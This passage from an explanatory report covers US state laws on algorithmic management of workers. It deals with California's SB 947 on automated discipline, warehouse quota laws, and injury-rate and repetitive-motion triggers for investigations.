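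### State laws in the US

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026 after vetoing an earlier version in 2025, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the bill. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it used the system and whom to contact.

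Automatic speed warnings like Amazon's would probably count as discipline, so a California employer could no longer send them without involving a person. But a reviewer would meet the requirement by confirming that a picker was among the slowest 5%. The review checks whether the data justify the warning, while the Soteria team worried that even accurate warnings might lead to injuries.

SB 947 also forbids employers from using an automated system to violate health and safety law, but it sets no limit on work pace and requires no monitoring of workers' health. While investigating a suspected violation, California's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief, which might include suspending a rule. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 200 unlawful warnings could cost an employer $100,000. A union agreement can waive the law if it does so clearly and protects workers from algorithmic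 management.

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other US state had a comparable ban when the bill passed. Since 2022, California has also barred warehouse employers from enforcing quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law, whether a person or software sets them. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, therefore slightly overstates the case when she says, in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), that there are "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management.

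Some of these laws use injury rates to trigger an investigation. Minnesota must open one if a warehouse's rate is at least 30% above the industry average, while California's Labor Commissioner must consider one at 50% above. With an average of 4.4 cases per 100 workers, a 500-person warehouse in Minnesota would need 29 cases in a year to trigger an investigation. A warehouse with average risk would reach that number by chance in about 9% of years. A dangerous new rule could also run for many months before its effect showed up in the annual figures.

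California's older rule on repetitive-motion injuries can apply much sooner. It takes effect when, within 12 months, doctors diagnose two workers who do the same task with such injuries, caused mainly by their work. The employer must then evaluate the job, correct or minimise the exposure, and train the workers. If the five pickers with numb hands worked in California, two diagnoses among them could trigger the rule.
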